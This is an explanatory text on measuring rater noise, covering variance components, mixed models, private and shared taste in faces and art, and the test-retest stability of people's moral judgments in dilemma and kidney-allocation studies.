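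Another way to make repeated items harder to recognise is to change names and incidental details, add new items and shuffle the order. But a name can suggest someone's age, sex or ethnicity, and raters may react to that. Showing each version first to half the raters prevents any average effect of the names from being mistaken for an effect of time. Individual reactions to the names will still inflate occasion noise, so the changes should be as neutral as possible. Shuffling also means that an item about a lie may follow one about a murder in January and one about a broken promise in June. Any effect of the neighbouring items then counts as occasion noise, whereas a fixed order would repeat that effect and make the raters look more consistent.

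Rewording the act itself is a bigger change. Suppose the January version says that the son "lied to his mother" and the June version says that he "spared her the truth". If Anna's label falls from 6 to 4, the cause could be the time or the wording. To separate them, researchers can repeat some items word for word and reword others, after the same gap. If labels change more often for the reworded items, the wording is probably responsible for the extra changes. But raters may also recognise fewer of the reworded items, and so repeat fewer answers from memory. This is less of a problem when the gap is long enough for them to forget most of their answers.

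*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the effects of wording and repetition when language models act as raters. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, under both reworded and repeated instructions. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average, but the interaction between wording and rater contributed 12.4%. Rewording therefore hardly changed the three models' average, but it affected the models differently. Messing requires every version to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By that standard, "spared her the truth" is a doubtful rewording because it presents the lie as a kindness.

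The raters' task also has to stay the same between rounds. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labels into parts similar to those above, including a rater's stable interpretation of a particular item. They tested their approach on a dataset in which four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same raters evaluated all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. A rater who rejected her own earlier answer may have had an unstable interpretation of the item, but she may also have read a colleague's better argument, or disliked her old explanation while still agreeing with the label. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of these rejections can't separate an unstable interpretation from the circumstances of the second round.

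They also estimate a variance between trials and treat it as variation within raters. If this term has a single value for each round, as its name suggests, it corresponds to the occasion term in the sum above and captures only changes that all four raters shared. Inconsistency in one rater's labels between rounds would fall under a different term.

For a language model, a second occasion is usually a fresh run with the same instructions. Shvets ran each model ten times in new sessions and treated agreement between those runs as a different kind of reliability from a person's agreement with herself months later. If the second question comes in the same conversation as the first, the model still has its earlier answer in its context, which is an extreme form of the memory problem.

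### Who comes back

Some raters don't return for a second sitting, and the ones who do are probably more consistent than average. Suppose half of a panel would repeat 90% of their verdicts and the other half 70%, so the average is 80%. If all of the consistent raters return but only half of the others do, the average among those who return is about 83%, so the researcher underestimates occasion noise.

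Researchers can cause the same problem through their choice of who repeats the judgments. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, the six people who did so were those who had labelled the most images. They may have been more practised or conscientious than the rest, in which case 0.788 is too high for the whole group.

Comparing the first labels of raters who returned with those of raters who didn't can show whether, for example, severe raters were more likely to leave, but not whether inconsistent raters were, because those who left never gave a second answer. Repeating a few items within the first session would give some measure of every rater's consistency, even if remembering their earlier answers made raters look more consistent than they were.

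### Repeating only the disputed items

Repeating only the items on which raters disagreed saves money, but disagreement on those items can fall even if nothing about the raters has changed. Suppose Anna and Ben give yes-or-no verdicts on 200 acts. On 100 clear cases they always agree, and on 100 borderline cases each of them tosses a coin. They will disagree on about 50 acts. If they judge only those 50 again, they will disagree on about 25, so the disagreement rate on those acts falls from 100% to 50%. This is regression to the mean. The researcher chose acts on which the coins had happened to land differently, and new tosses land differently only half the time.

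The choice also makes Anna look less consistent, because the second round leaves out the clear cases. She repeats her verdict on half of the 50 disputed acts, but would repeat it on 75% of all 200.

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2026) provide a real example in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. Three raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.525 to 0.627. Gailit and colleagues then selected the 220 texts on which one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. They added 30 texts with small or moderate differences as controls, and asked the three raters to score all 250 again after four months.

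Two raters agreed to do so, and they were the pair with the highest correlation in the first round. The third rater had favoured the ends of the scale, giving 391 texts a score of 0 and 234 a score of 100.

On the selected texts, the three first-round correlations between raters were −0.089, −0.237 and 0.148, according to the table of results (the accompanying text omits the minus signs). The correlation between the two raters who returned was therefore at most 0.148 in the first round, but it was 0.678 in the second. Their second-round scores correlated less strongly with their own first-round scores (0.579 and 0.419) than with each other.

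The second round did not necessarily produce better labels, because selecting texts for large differences lowers the first-round correlations. On all 1,000 texts, the same two raters had a correlation of 0.627, so in the second round they roughly returned to their usual level of agreement.

The recovery suggests that many of the large differences were temporary, since differences that came from settled views of the texts should have reappeared four months later. It could also mean that the two raters had come to understand the task more alike in the meantime. Memory seems an unlikely explanation, since both raters recognised some texts but said they didn't remember their scores. The surrounding texts may have affected some scores, as one rater suspected that reading several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one.

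None of this shows how much of the disagreement over the other 780 texts was temporary. The correlations of 0.579 and 0.419 probably understate how consistent the two raters would have been on the full set. Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 score all 1,000 texts three times, and its runs correlated with one another at about 0.98. Comparing that figure with the human ones would exaggerate how much more consistent the model was, because the two raters relabelled mostly disputed texts, whereas the model rescored all of them.

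The 30 controls don't solve the problem, because Gailit and colleagues chose them by their first-round scores too. Fourteen of them were texts on which the raters had differed by less than 3 points. Some of that closeness must have been chance, so differences on those texts would tend to grow in the second round. A random sample of all 1,000 texts would have avoided both distortions. Researchers who want to study disputed items can still repeat extra ones, provided they estimate occasion noise from the random sample alone.

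## How are the shares calculated from repeated ratings?

In an invented example, Carla, Anna and Ben rate how wrong four acts are, from 1 to 7, and rate them again some weeks later. Each cell holds a rater's first and second rating of an act.

| | Act A | Act B | Act C | Act D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 7, 7 | 4, 6 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| Anna | 7, 7 | 3, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4, 4 | 5, 7 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
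| Average | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The simplest calculation treats a rater's two ratings of the same item as interchangeable, so it divides the variance among only four sources: items, raters, the item-by-rater interaction and the remainder.

### Mean squares

The calculation starts by dividing each source's sum of squared deviations by the number of independent comparisons it is based on, which gives a mean square for that source.

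For the remainder, each deviation is the difference between a rating and its cell's average. Six of the twelve pairs are identical. In the other six, the ratings are two points apart, so each lies one point from the average, and the squared deviations sum to 12. Each of the twelve pairs provides one comparison, so the mean square is 12/12, or 1.

The item averages are 6, 5, 3 and 2, which differ from the grand mean of 4 by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 10, and each average comes from six ratings, so the sum of squares for items is 6 × 10, or 60. The four differences must add up to zero, so only three can vary independently, and the mean square for items is 60/3, or 20. The three rater averages differ from the grand mean by 0, 1 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and each average comes from eight ratings, so the sum of squares for raters is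 8 × 2, or 16. Only two of these differences can vary independently, so the mean square for raters is 16/2, or 8.

The interaction is the part of a cell's average that the act's average and the rater's severity don't explain. Act B averages 5 and Ben is one point milder than average, so we expect him to give it 4. His average for B is 6, which leaves 2 points unexplained. The squares of all twelve leftovers add up to 14. Each cell has two ratings, so we double the sum to 28. Dividing by the (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 independent comparisons gives a mean square of 4.67.

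These mean squares aren't yet the variance components, because each also contains noise from other sources. Ben's average for B rests on only two ratings, for example, so part of his leftover is occasion noise. Purdue University's *Lecture 11*, a set of notes for a statistics course, gives the expected value of each mean square in this kind of design. With three raters, four items and two ratings per cell, and with each name standing for a variance, they are:

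remainder = occasion noise

item-by-rater = occasion noise + 2 × stable pattern

raters = occasion noise + 2 × stable pattern + 8 × level noise

items = occasion noise + 2 × stable pattern + 6 × item variance

Solving these from the top gives the components:

| Component | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item variance | (20 − 4.67)/6 | 2.56 | 44% |
| Level noise | (8 − 4.67)/8 | 0.42 | 7% |
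| Stable pattern | (4.67 − 1)/2 | 1.83 | 32% |
| Occasion noise | 1 | 1.00 | 17% |

So these raters disagree mostly over particular acts, and most of that disagreement would recur if they rated the acts again.

With only one rating per cell, the stable pattern and occasion noise would merge into one component, as in the sentencing study. Its expected variance would be 2.83, or 49% of the total. The estimate would also be very rough. The merged component is 58.5% of the total when calculated from the first ratings alone, and 30.8% when calculated from the second ratings alone.

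All three raters raised their ratings of act B by two points at the second sitting, perhaps because of something in the news. The calculation counts this shared change as occasion noise because it treats the repeats as interchangeable. If a rater's mood lasts a whole sitting, the calculation correctly counts its variance as occasion noise, but it also adds half that amount to level noise and subtracts it from the estimate of the stable pattern. If all the raters answer in the same two sittings, researchers can avoid this by adding terms for occasion, item-by-occasion and rater-by-occasion. In the example, this raises the estimate of the stable pattern from 1.83 to 2.08.

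### The same estimate from a mixed model

Most researchers now leave the arithmetic to a mixed model, which combines fixed quantities, such as the grand mean, with random ones, such as each rater's severity. Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe a widely used program for this in the statistical language R. The model for the example is:

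```
lmer(label ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | rater) + (1 | item:rater), data = ratings)
```

Each label is modeled as the grand mean plus shifts for the item, the rater and their interaction, plus a remainder. The first `1` in the formula stands for the grand mean. For each bracketed term, the program estimates the variance of one set of shifts. It adds the remainder automatically.

The program estimates the variances by assuming that each set of shifts follows a bell curve. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the variances that make the observed labels most probable, but it treats the estimated grand mean as the true one, which makes the variances slightly too small. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this, much as dividing by three rather than four does for the four item averages above. When every cell has the same number of ratings and no estimate is negative, REML gives the same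 answers as the mean squares, so the code above would reproduce the table.

With only one rating per cell, `lmer` stops with an error by default, because each shift for an item and rater would apply to a single label and couldn't be distinguished from the remainder. Researchers can drop the last bracket to make the model run, but the remainder then includes the stable pattern.

### Negative estimates, wide intervals and missing labels

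Subtracting mean squares can produce a negative estimate of a variance, although a true variance can't be negative. This can easily happen by chance when the true variance is zero or small. In an example from the Purdue notes, three operators each measured twenty manufactured parts twice. The interaction had a mean square of 0.71 and the remainder had one of 0.99, so the estimated variance of the interaction was (0.71 − 0.99)/2, or −0.14. In the example with Carla, Anna and Ben, adding the terms for occasion gives an estimated variance of −0.17 for the occasion term itself.

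REML reports zero where a variance estimate would otherwise be negative, which can also change the other estimates. In the Purdue example, this lowered the remainder from 0.99 to 0.88. The estimate for the stable pattern can therefore be zero even when raters have lasting reactions to particular items, either because the study was too small to detect them or because moods lasting whole sittings pushed the estimate down.

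With few raters, even a positive estimate can be almost useless. The Purdue notes estimate the variance between the three operators at 0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 270,781. Another standard method gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.08 for the same variance. The interval for the variance between the twenty parts is much more useful, running from 5.9 to 22.2 around an estimate of 10.3.

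Three raters, Carla, Anna and Ben, are also too few to estimate level noise firmly. The mean square for raters is 1.7 times the mean square for the interaction. Even if raters did not differ in severity, a study of this size would produce a ratio at least that high about a quarter of the time.

A larger study improves the estimates of some components more than others. The table below uses a standard approximation, in which the standard error of a mean square is the mean square times the square root of 2/(number of comparisons). The calculations use the components from the example as the true values.

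| Component | Variance | Standard error, 3 raters and 4 acts | Standard error, 60 raters and 30 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 2.56 | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Level noise | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.09 |
| Stable pattern | 1.83 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| Occasion noise | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Item variance remains the least certain estimate because its precision depends mainly on the number of acts, however many people judge them. Using thirty raters and sixty acts would need the same 3,600 ratings, but would lower the standard error to about 0.48 for item variance and raise it to 0.12 for level noise. Since every share is a fraction of the total variance, an uncertain item variance makes all the shares uncertain.

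The equations for the mean squares also assume that every cell has the same number of ratings. Purdue University's *Experiments with Random Effects* gives a correction for the simplest unbalanced case, where labels differ only by rater. If three raters label 2, 4 and 6 acts, the calculation uses 3.67 labels per rater instead of the average of 4, because raters with few labels add less information. With several sources of variance, a mixed model is easier, and it can use whatever combinations of rater and item exist. This matters when most combinations are missing. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces, with about 7,000 raters and 3,000 pictures, so the ratings covered at most about 3% of the 21 million possible pairs.

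No model can correct for all missing ratings, though. If the raters who find an act most upsetting skip it, the remaining labels will be too mild and too similar.

### Raters who stretch or compress the scale

The model allows each rater to be harsher or milder by a fixed number of points, but raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose half of them rate every act 1.5 times as far from the midpoint as the average rater does, and the other half rate it 0.5 times as far. If an act averages two points above the midpoint, the first half rate it three points above and the second half rate it one point above. With an item variance of 4, the model will give a stable pattern variance of 1, even if all the raters hold the same moral views. The federal judges who lengthen every sentence by a fixed proportion, rather than a fixed number of years, create the same appearance of disagreement.

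One check is to compare each rater's averages with the overall averages. Carla's are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the overall averages are 6, 5, 3 and 2. By a fitted line, she spreads her ratings about 1.4 times as widely as the group. The figure is 0.5 for Anna and 1.1 for Ben. These differences in spread account for 30% of the interaction's sum of squares. They use two of its six independent comparisons, so they would account for about a third even if the leftovers were random. The check therefore gives no sign that stretching causes the stable pattern.

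The order of the acts is also informative, because stretching a scale cannot reverse it. Carla rated A above B both times and Ben rated B above A both times, so they differ in more than how they use numbers. Anna's reversal is less convincing, because she put C above B at the first sitting and B above C at the second.

Some researchers rescale each rater's labels to the same mean and standard deviation before comparing them. This removes stretching, but it can also remove real differences in moral views. Someone who thinks all lies are about equally bad will rate them within a narrow range, and rescaling would exaggerate the small differences between their ratings. Rescaling also treats raters unequally if some are more erratic than others, because occasion noise widens the spread of a rater's labels.

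Ratings at the ends of the scale also have less room to change. Carla and Anna gave act A a 7 both times, but they couldn't have gone higher at the second sitting even if they had wanted to. Five of the six changed pairs in the example concern B and C, the acts nearest the middle. The model assumes the same occasion noise for every act, so it can overstate how consistent raters are about borderline acts and understate how consistent they are about extreme ones.

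### Private and shared taste

These calculations are well established in research on beauty and first impressions, where psychologists want to know how much people's tastes agree. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, objected to the common claim that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Researchers had based that claim on Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the average over all raters. With 80 raters, alpha reaches 0.90 even if any two people's ratings correlate at only 0.10.

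But a low correlation between two people doesn't prove that taste is private either. If it is 0.40, and people's own ratings on two occasions also have a correlation of 0.40, they agree with one another as well as they agree with themselves. Everything stable in their ratings would then be shared. Hönekopp therefore asked people to rate the same faces twice, a week apart, and defined a "beholder index", the private share of the stable variance:

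beholder index 1 = stable pattern / (stable pattern + item variance)

beholder index 2 = (stable pattern + level noise) / (stable pattern + level noise + item variance)

An index of 0 means all stable differences between ratings come from shared taste, and an index of 1 means they all come from private taste. Neither formula includes occasion noise. For Carla, Anna and Ben, the two indices are 0.42 and 0.47.

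In Hönekopp's first experiment, about thirty people rated 77 faces. The mean squares were 1.776 for the interaction and 0.387 for the remainder, so the variance of the stable pattern was (1.776 − 0.387)/2, or 0.694. The variance between faces was 0.721, which gives a first index of 0.49. The index was 0.56 in a second experiment with Asian, Black and white faces and raters, and 0.44 in a third with a hundred students. Hönekopp concluded that private and shared taste matter about equally. The week between sittings was short enough for some people to remember their ratings, which would make private taste look stronger. But he sensibly showed people all the faces briefly before they rated any, to keep their use of the scale from drifting.

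The index has two versions because a severe rater, who gives every face a low rating, may dislike them all or may just avoid high numbers. Hönekopp tested this in the third experiment by timing how long people looked at each face before rating it. People looked longer at attractive faces, and those who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look longer. The correlations in the four combinations of men and women were between 0.23 and 0.31, and three of them were statistically significant. This suggests that some of the difference in average ratings reflects real liking, but the correlations are small enough that habits of using the scale could also explain much of it.

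The choice of version can make a large difference. In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022), 99 people judged how masculine, feminine or trustworthy 120 faces looked. The analysis followed a procedure by Martinez, Funk and Todorov that estimates components for the item, the rater and their interaction, and treats the item component as shared and the interaction as idiosyncratic. The rater component is ambiguous, for the same reason as in Hönekopp's study. For trustworthiness, the idiosyncratic share was around 20% without the rater component and 65% with it. A rater who clicks haphazardly between 5 and 7 also contributes to the rater component, even though their ratings don't distinguish between faces.

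Like the ICC, the index depends on the choice of items. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, the first index rose to 0.84, and for the most and least attractive faces it fell to 0.35. The variance from the stable pattern was similar in the two sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance between faces was 0.13 in the middling set and 1.26 in the extreme set. A moral dataset made up of borderline cases would have a high index for the same reason, even if its raters were no more idiosyncratic than other raters. It is therefore safer to compare the variance components as well as the index.

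Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, provide enough detail for such a comparison. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, twice, a week apart. About half of the women rated them by their own taste, with these results:

| Component | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.46 (15.9%) | 1.18 (44.7%) |
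| Level noise | 0.38 (13.2%) | 0.26 (9.9%) |
| Stable pattern | 1.34 (46.5%) | 0.68 (25.7%) |
| Remainder and all terms for the session | 0.70 (24.4%) | 0.52 (19.7%) |
| Beholder index 1 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Beholder index 2 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The index is higher for art partly because the artworks differed less than the faces in average appeal. The stable pattern was also twice as large for art as for faces, so the women did have more individual reactions to the art. Leder and colleagues write at one point that private taste explained around 75% of the total variance in the ratings of art, but that figure is its share of the stable variance. The stable pattern made up 46.5% of the total variance, or about 60% when combined with level noise.

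The other women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. For art, the first index fell from 0.74 to 0.68 because the stable pattern shrank from 1.34 to 0.97. The fall doesn't show a move towards shared taste, since the item variance was almost the same in both groups (0.46 and 0.45). The remainder grew from 0.65 to 0.79, so these women were apparently less consistent when they guessed at other people's taste. For faces, the item variance did rise, from 1.18 to 1.43.

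Leder and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and did not test whether the indices differed, because estimates of variance components usually don't follow a bell curve, so a standard error can be misleading. Simulating many datasets from the fitted model and calculating the index for each gives an approximate interval. Without intervals, the difference between 0.74 and 0.68 could easily be chance. The difference between art and faces is much larger, and the index for faces is close to the one Hönekopp found when women rated men (0.37).

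The shares may also depend on the question that raters answer. Albohn and colleagues report a shared part of about 60% for judgments of masculinity and femininity but less than 4% for trustworthiness. The form of the answer may matter too. An early version of *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reported that yes-or-no answers increased the shared part, but the abstract of the published version (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) lists only the type of judgment and the diversity of the faces as conditions examined. A share calculated for "how wrong is this?" may therefore not apply to "should this be punished?", even with the same raters and acts.

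Published shares do not always describe everyone who took part. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings by Australian twins, who rated some images twice. Differences between individuals, including their general level of liking, accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. But before fitting the model, Bignardi and colleagues excluded everyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. This is reasonable if the aim is to study settled tastes, but it removes many of the people with the most occasion noise and so makes the other shares larger.

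Such a cutoff can also remove people who are fairly consistent. Someone who finds all the images about equally pleasant and wavers between 4 and 5 may have a correlation near zero, even though none of their ratings change by more than a point. In a moral study, the same rule would exclude a rater who considers all the acts about equally wrong.

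## How often do people contradict their own moral labels, and why?

We can't infer how steady moral labels are from the ratings of faces and artworks, since someone may waver over an abstract painting but never over a killing. Evidence on repeated moral judgments is scarce. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews repeated labels for text in general and finds that evidence on those is scarce too.

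Three studies collected repeated moral judgments of particular cases in enough detail to be useful here. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-authored all three, so they are less independent than studies by three separate teams.

### One life against five, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave participants six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again in the same order, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise. Of the 461 people who started, most of them British, 288 completed both sittings and passed the attention checks.

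| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. The last column shows the more serious changes, in which people switched between "should" and "should not". These switches averaged 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale, though one could be as small as a step from 3 to 5. Roughly another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

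If moral questions have correct answers, these crossings give a minimum for the number of mistakes, even if nobody knows what the correct answers are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances can't both be right. If 14% of the pairs of ratings are incompatible, at least one rating in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 7% of all ratings are wrong. The true share could be far higher, because a person can make the same mistake twice.

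The crossings were spread across many people rather than concentrated in an erratic few. About 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it on one dilemma, and 21% on two or more. If everyone had been equally likely to cross on a given dilemma, about 41% would never have crossed, which is close to the actual figure. Removing the least consistent raters from a dataset like this one would therefore leave most of the inconsistency in place.

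### What a correlation of 0.66 means

Each correlation in the table compares people's first ratings of one dilemma with their second ratings of it. The dilemma itself is the same for everyone, so its average rating drops out. The differences that remain come from the raters' severity, their lasting reactions to that dilemma and occasion noise, and only the first two should recur. For one item, then:

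test-retest correlation = (level noise² + stable pattern noise²) / (level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²)

A correlation of 0.66 therefore means that about two thirds of the variance between raters is stable and about a third is not. Its square, 0.44, is the share of the variance in the second ratings that the first ratings predict. This share is lower because the first ratings also contain noise.

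The unstable third is a share of the variance between raters, not of the total variance in a set of labels. In the example with Carla, Anna and Ben, occasion noise made up only 17% of the total variance because much of it came from differences between the acts. But the same components imply a test-retest correlation of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, so these invented raters are about as steady as the real ones.

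This reading of the correlation depends on three assumptions. First, the noise at the first sitting must be unrelated to the noise at the second. Anyone who copies a remembered rating, or stays in the same bad mood all week, makes the correlation too high. Second, the spread of each kind of variation must be about the same at both sittings. Third, the lasting part of each rating must stay the same between sittings, except for changes that all raters share. If Ben thinks about a dilemma for a week and changes his view for good, the formula counts the change as occasion noise. If all the raters became a point harsher, the correlation would not change.

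A correlation can also be low because raters agree with each other. The Transplant dilemma had the fewest changes and the fewest crossings in the table, but the second-lowest correlation. In the usual version, a surgeon could kill one person and give the organs to five patients. Most participants presumably thought he should not, so there would be little stable variance between them. If occasion noise has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.75 when the stable variance is 3 and 0.60 when it is 1.5, although the raters are equally consistent in both cases.

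In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017), 122 adults said yes or no to actions in five sacrificial dilemmas, then did so again at least eight days later. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that their overall figure matches it. But the 2017 correlation compares each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas theirs is the average of six correlations for single dilemmas.

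The match between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because averages should be steadier than single answers, as much of the noise cancels out. Suppose level noise and the stable pattern have equal variances, and noise is independent across answers. If single answers have a test-retest correlation of 0.66, averages over five dilemmas should then have one of about 0.85. Conversely, if the averages have a correlation of 0.66, single answers should have one of only about 0.39. Part of the gap could arise because yes-or-no answers carry less information than a seven-point scale, or because a mood that affects all five answers doesn't cancel out.

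The same difficulty affects the comparison with moral questionnaires. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wondered whether judgments of sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable, since the dilemmas are designed to be hard, but their result didn't stand out from published figures for other measures. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general moral statements, one study found test-retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for the five scores, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.61 over five weeks among 307 people, for a score based on how much moral concern ten entities deserve, from a family member to an apple tree. These scores all combine several answers, so the single answers behind them are probably less stable. By this comparison, judgments of single dilemmas may be more stable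 than most, though the longer gaps and different scales make that uncertain.

An average over people tells us even less about how often individuals contradict themselves. Hannikainen (2018), in *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?*, had a panel judge several dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. The average would also have stayed the same if a quarter of the panel had become more permissive and another quarter stricter by the same amount.

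### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

With only two sittings, we can't tell whether a rater who changed an answer was evenly torn or had one odd day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated its items many more times. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They judged sixty pairs per session and could take part in ten sessions over two weeks.

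In Study One, the descriptions covered the decades of life the patient would gain, child dependents, past drinking and past crimes. In Study Two, they covered the years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, while most of the others were random. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The analysis includes the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

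Response stability, calculated for each repeated pair of patients, is the share of a rater's answers that match that rater's more frequent answer. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%.

In Study Two, average stability was 99.0%, 99.6% and 99.4% for the three easy pairs, on which nearly all participants agreed, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% for the three disputed pairs. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Accidental clicks can't explain much of this instability, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. In Study One, the pairs meant to be disputed had stabilities between 89.7% and 95.3%, but only the least stable of them actually divided the participants.

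Response stability can't fall below 50%, so it looks higher than one might expect. Even someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over twenty presentations, because one patient would usually be chosen slightly more often by chance.

With a stability of 86%, a rater's second answer will contradict the first more than 14% of the time. If a rater gives the less frequent answer 14% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Stability varied between raters, which lowers this figure for a given average. Allowing for the reported spread, two answers from the same person to a disputed pair differed about a fifth of the time. That is somewhat higher than the 14% crossing rate in the sacrificial dilemmas, but participants there could also choose the midpoint, which the kidney task didn't allow.

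Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind, with eight features per patient. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the other four, the features were split two against two or four against four. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and were more consistent on the two lopsided pairs.

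These results come from 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, about a third of the 1,227 who took part and passed the attention checks. If steadier people were more likely to return, the true rates of departure are higher than the measured ones. They are also higher because each person saw a repeated pair as few as six times, which inflates measured stability. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have a stability of about 66% over six presentations and 62% over ten.

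### Haste, complicated cases and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that slower answers were more stable, as they should be if haste caused the changes. In Study Two, average stability was 93.1% over all the repeated pairs and 92.1% when they counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. On the disputed pairs, answers that went against the rater's usual choice averaged 11.4 to 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for the usual answers. Keswani and colleagues also found that people were a little less stable on pairs that took them longer.

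Hard choices probably both slow people down and make them waver, so the result doesn't show that thinking makes people inconsistent. It is also weak evidence about raters who rush through a task to get paid, because these participants had passed attention checks.

The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either. The three disputed pairs in Study Two differed on all five features, but so did one of the easy pairs, which had a stability of 99.0%. Its first patient would gain twenty years of life rather than five, had two elderly dependents rather than none, had waited longer and was not overweight. Only the expected working hours favoured the second patient. Participants could choose easily because four of the five features favoured the same patient.

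The best predictor of stability was how close the choice was for that particular person. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates from someone's choices how much weight they give to each feature. The weights add up to a score for each patient, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the person is to choose one over the other:

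log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

Suppose each year of life gained is worth 1 point to Anna and each dependent is worth 6. A patient with ten years to gain and one dependent scores 16, and a patient with fifteen years to gain and no dependents scores 15. With a difference of 1 point, the model predicts that Anna will choose the first patient 73% of the time. With a difference of 4 points, the prediction would be 98%.

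For the disputed pairs in Study Two, the size of this difference correlated at 0.43 with response stability. But Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's choices, including those on repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of each session. If a rater changed their answer on a repeated pair, that would have pulled the pair's two scores closer together, so part of the correlation may be circular.

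Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from the other pairs only, and they also found less stability on close calls. But their measure makes every pair look close for someone who answers haphazardly, because that person gets small weights for everything. Boerstler and colleagues prevented that by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since neither flaw affects both studies, the link between close calls and instability is probably real.

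Some changed answers aren't contradictions. If Anna thinks two patients deserve the kidney equally but has to pick one, she doesn't contradict her own view by choosing one on Monday and the other on Friday. Boerstler and colleagues accept that some of the instability may be this kind of indifference, though they add that the patients would not be indifferent. Adding an "equal" option would show how much of the instability comes from forcing a choice. It wouldn't remove all of it, because the scale for the sacrificial dilemmas had a midpoint and people's answers still moved from one side to the other.

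None of the three studies tested whether the circumstances of each sitting mattered. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, alcohol and bad smells as possible influences, and cite research for and against each. They also looked for signs that people had become more confident by the second sitting, which should have pushed ratings towards the ends of the scale. Among the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% moved away from it, about what would be expected by chance.

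### A change of mind or a passing one?

If Anna changes her answer because she has found a better argument, the change isn't occasion noise. Two sittings aren't enough to tell a change of mind from occasion noise, since either could produce a 6 followed by a 2. A third sitting helps, because a change of mind should usually last (6, 2, 2), while a passing influence should often wear off (6, 2, 6).

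Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third sitting, again after six to eight days, and got 241 usable responses. Ratings were somewhat steadier this time, with an average correlation of 0.74 between the second and third sittings and 12% of ratings crossing the midpoint. The people who returned may have been more consistent than the rest, or they may have begun to settle on their answers or remember them.

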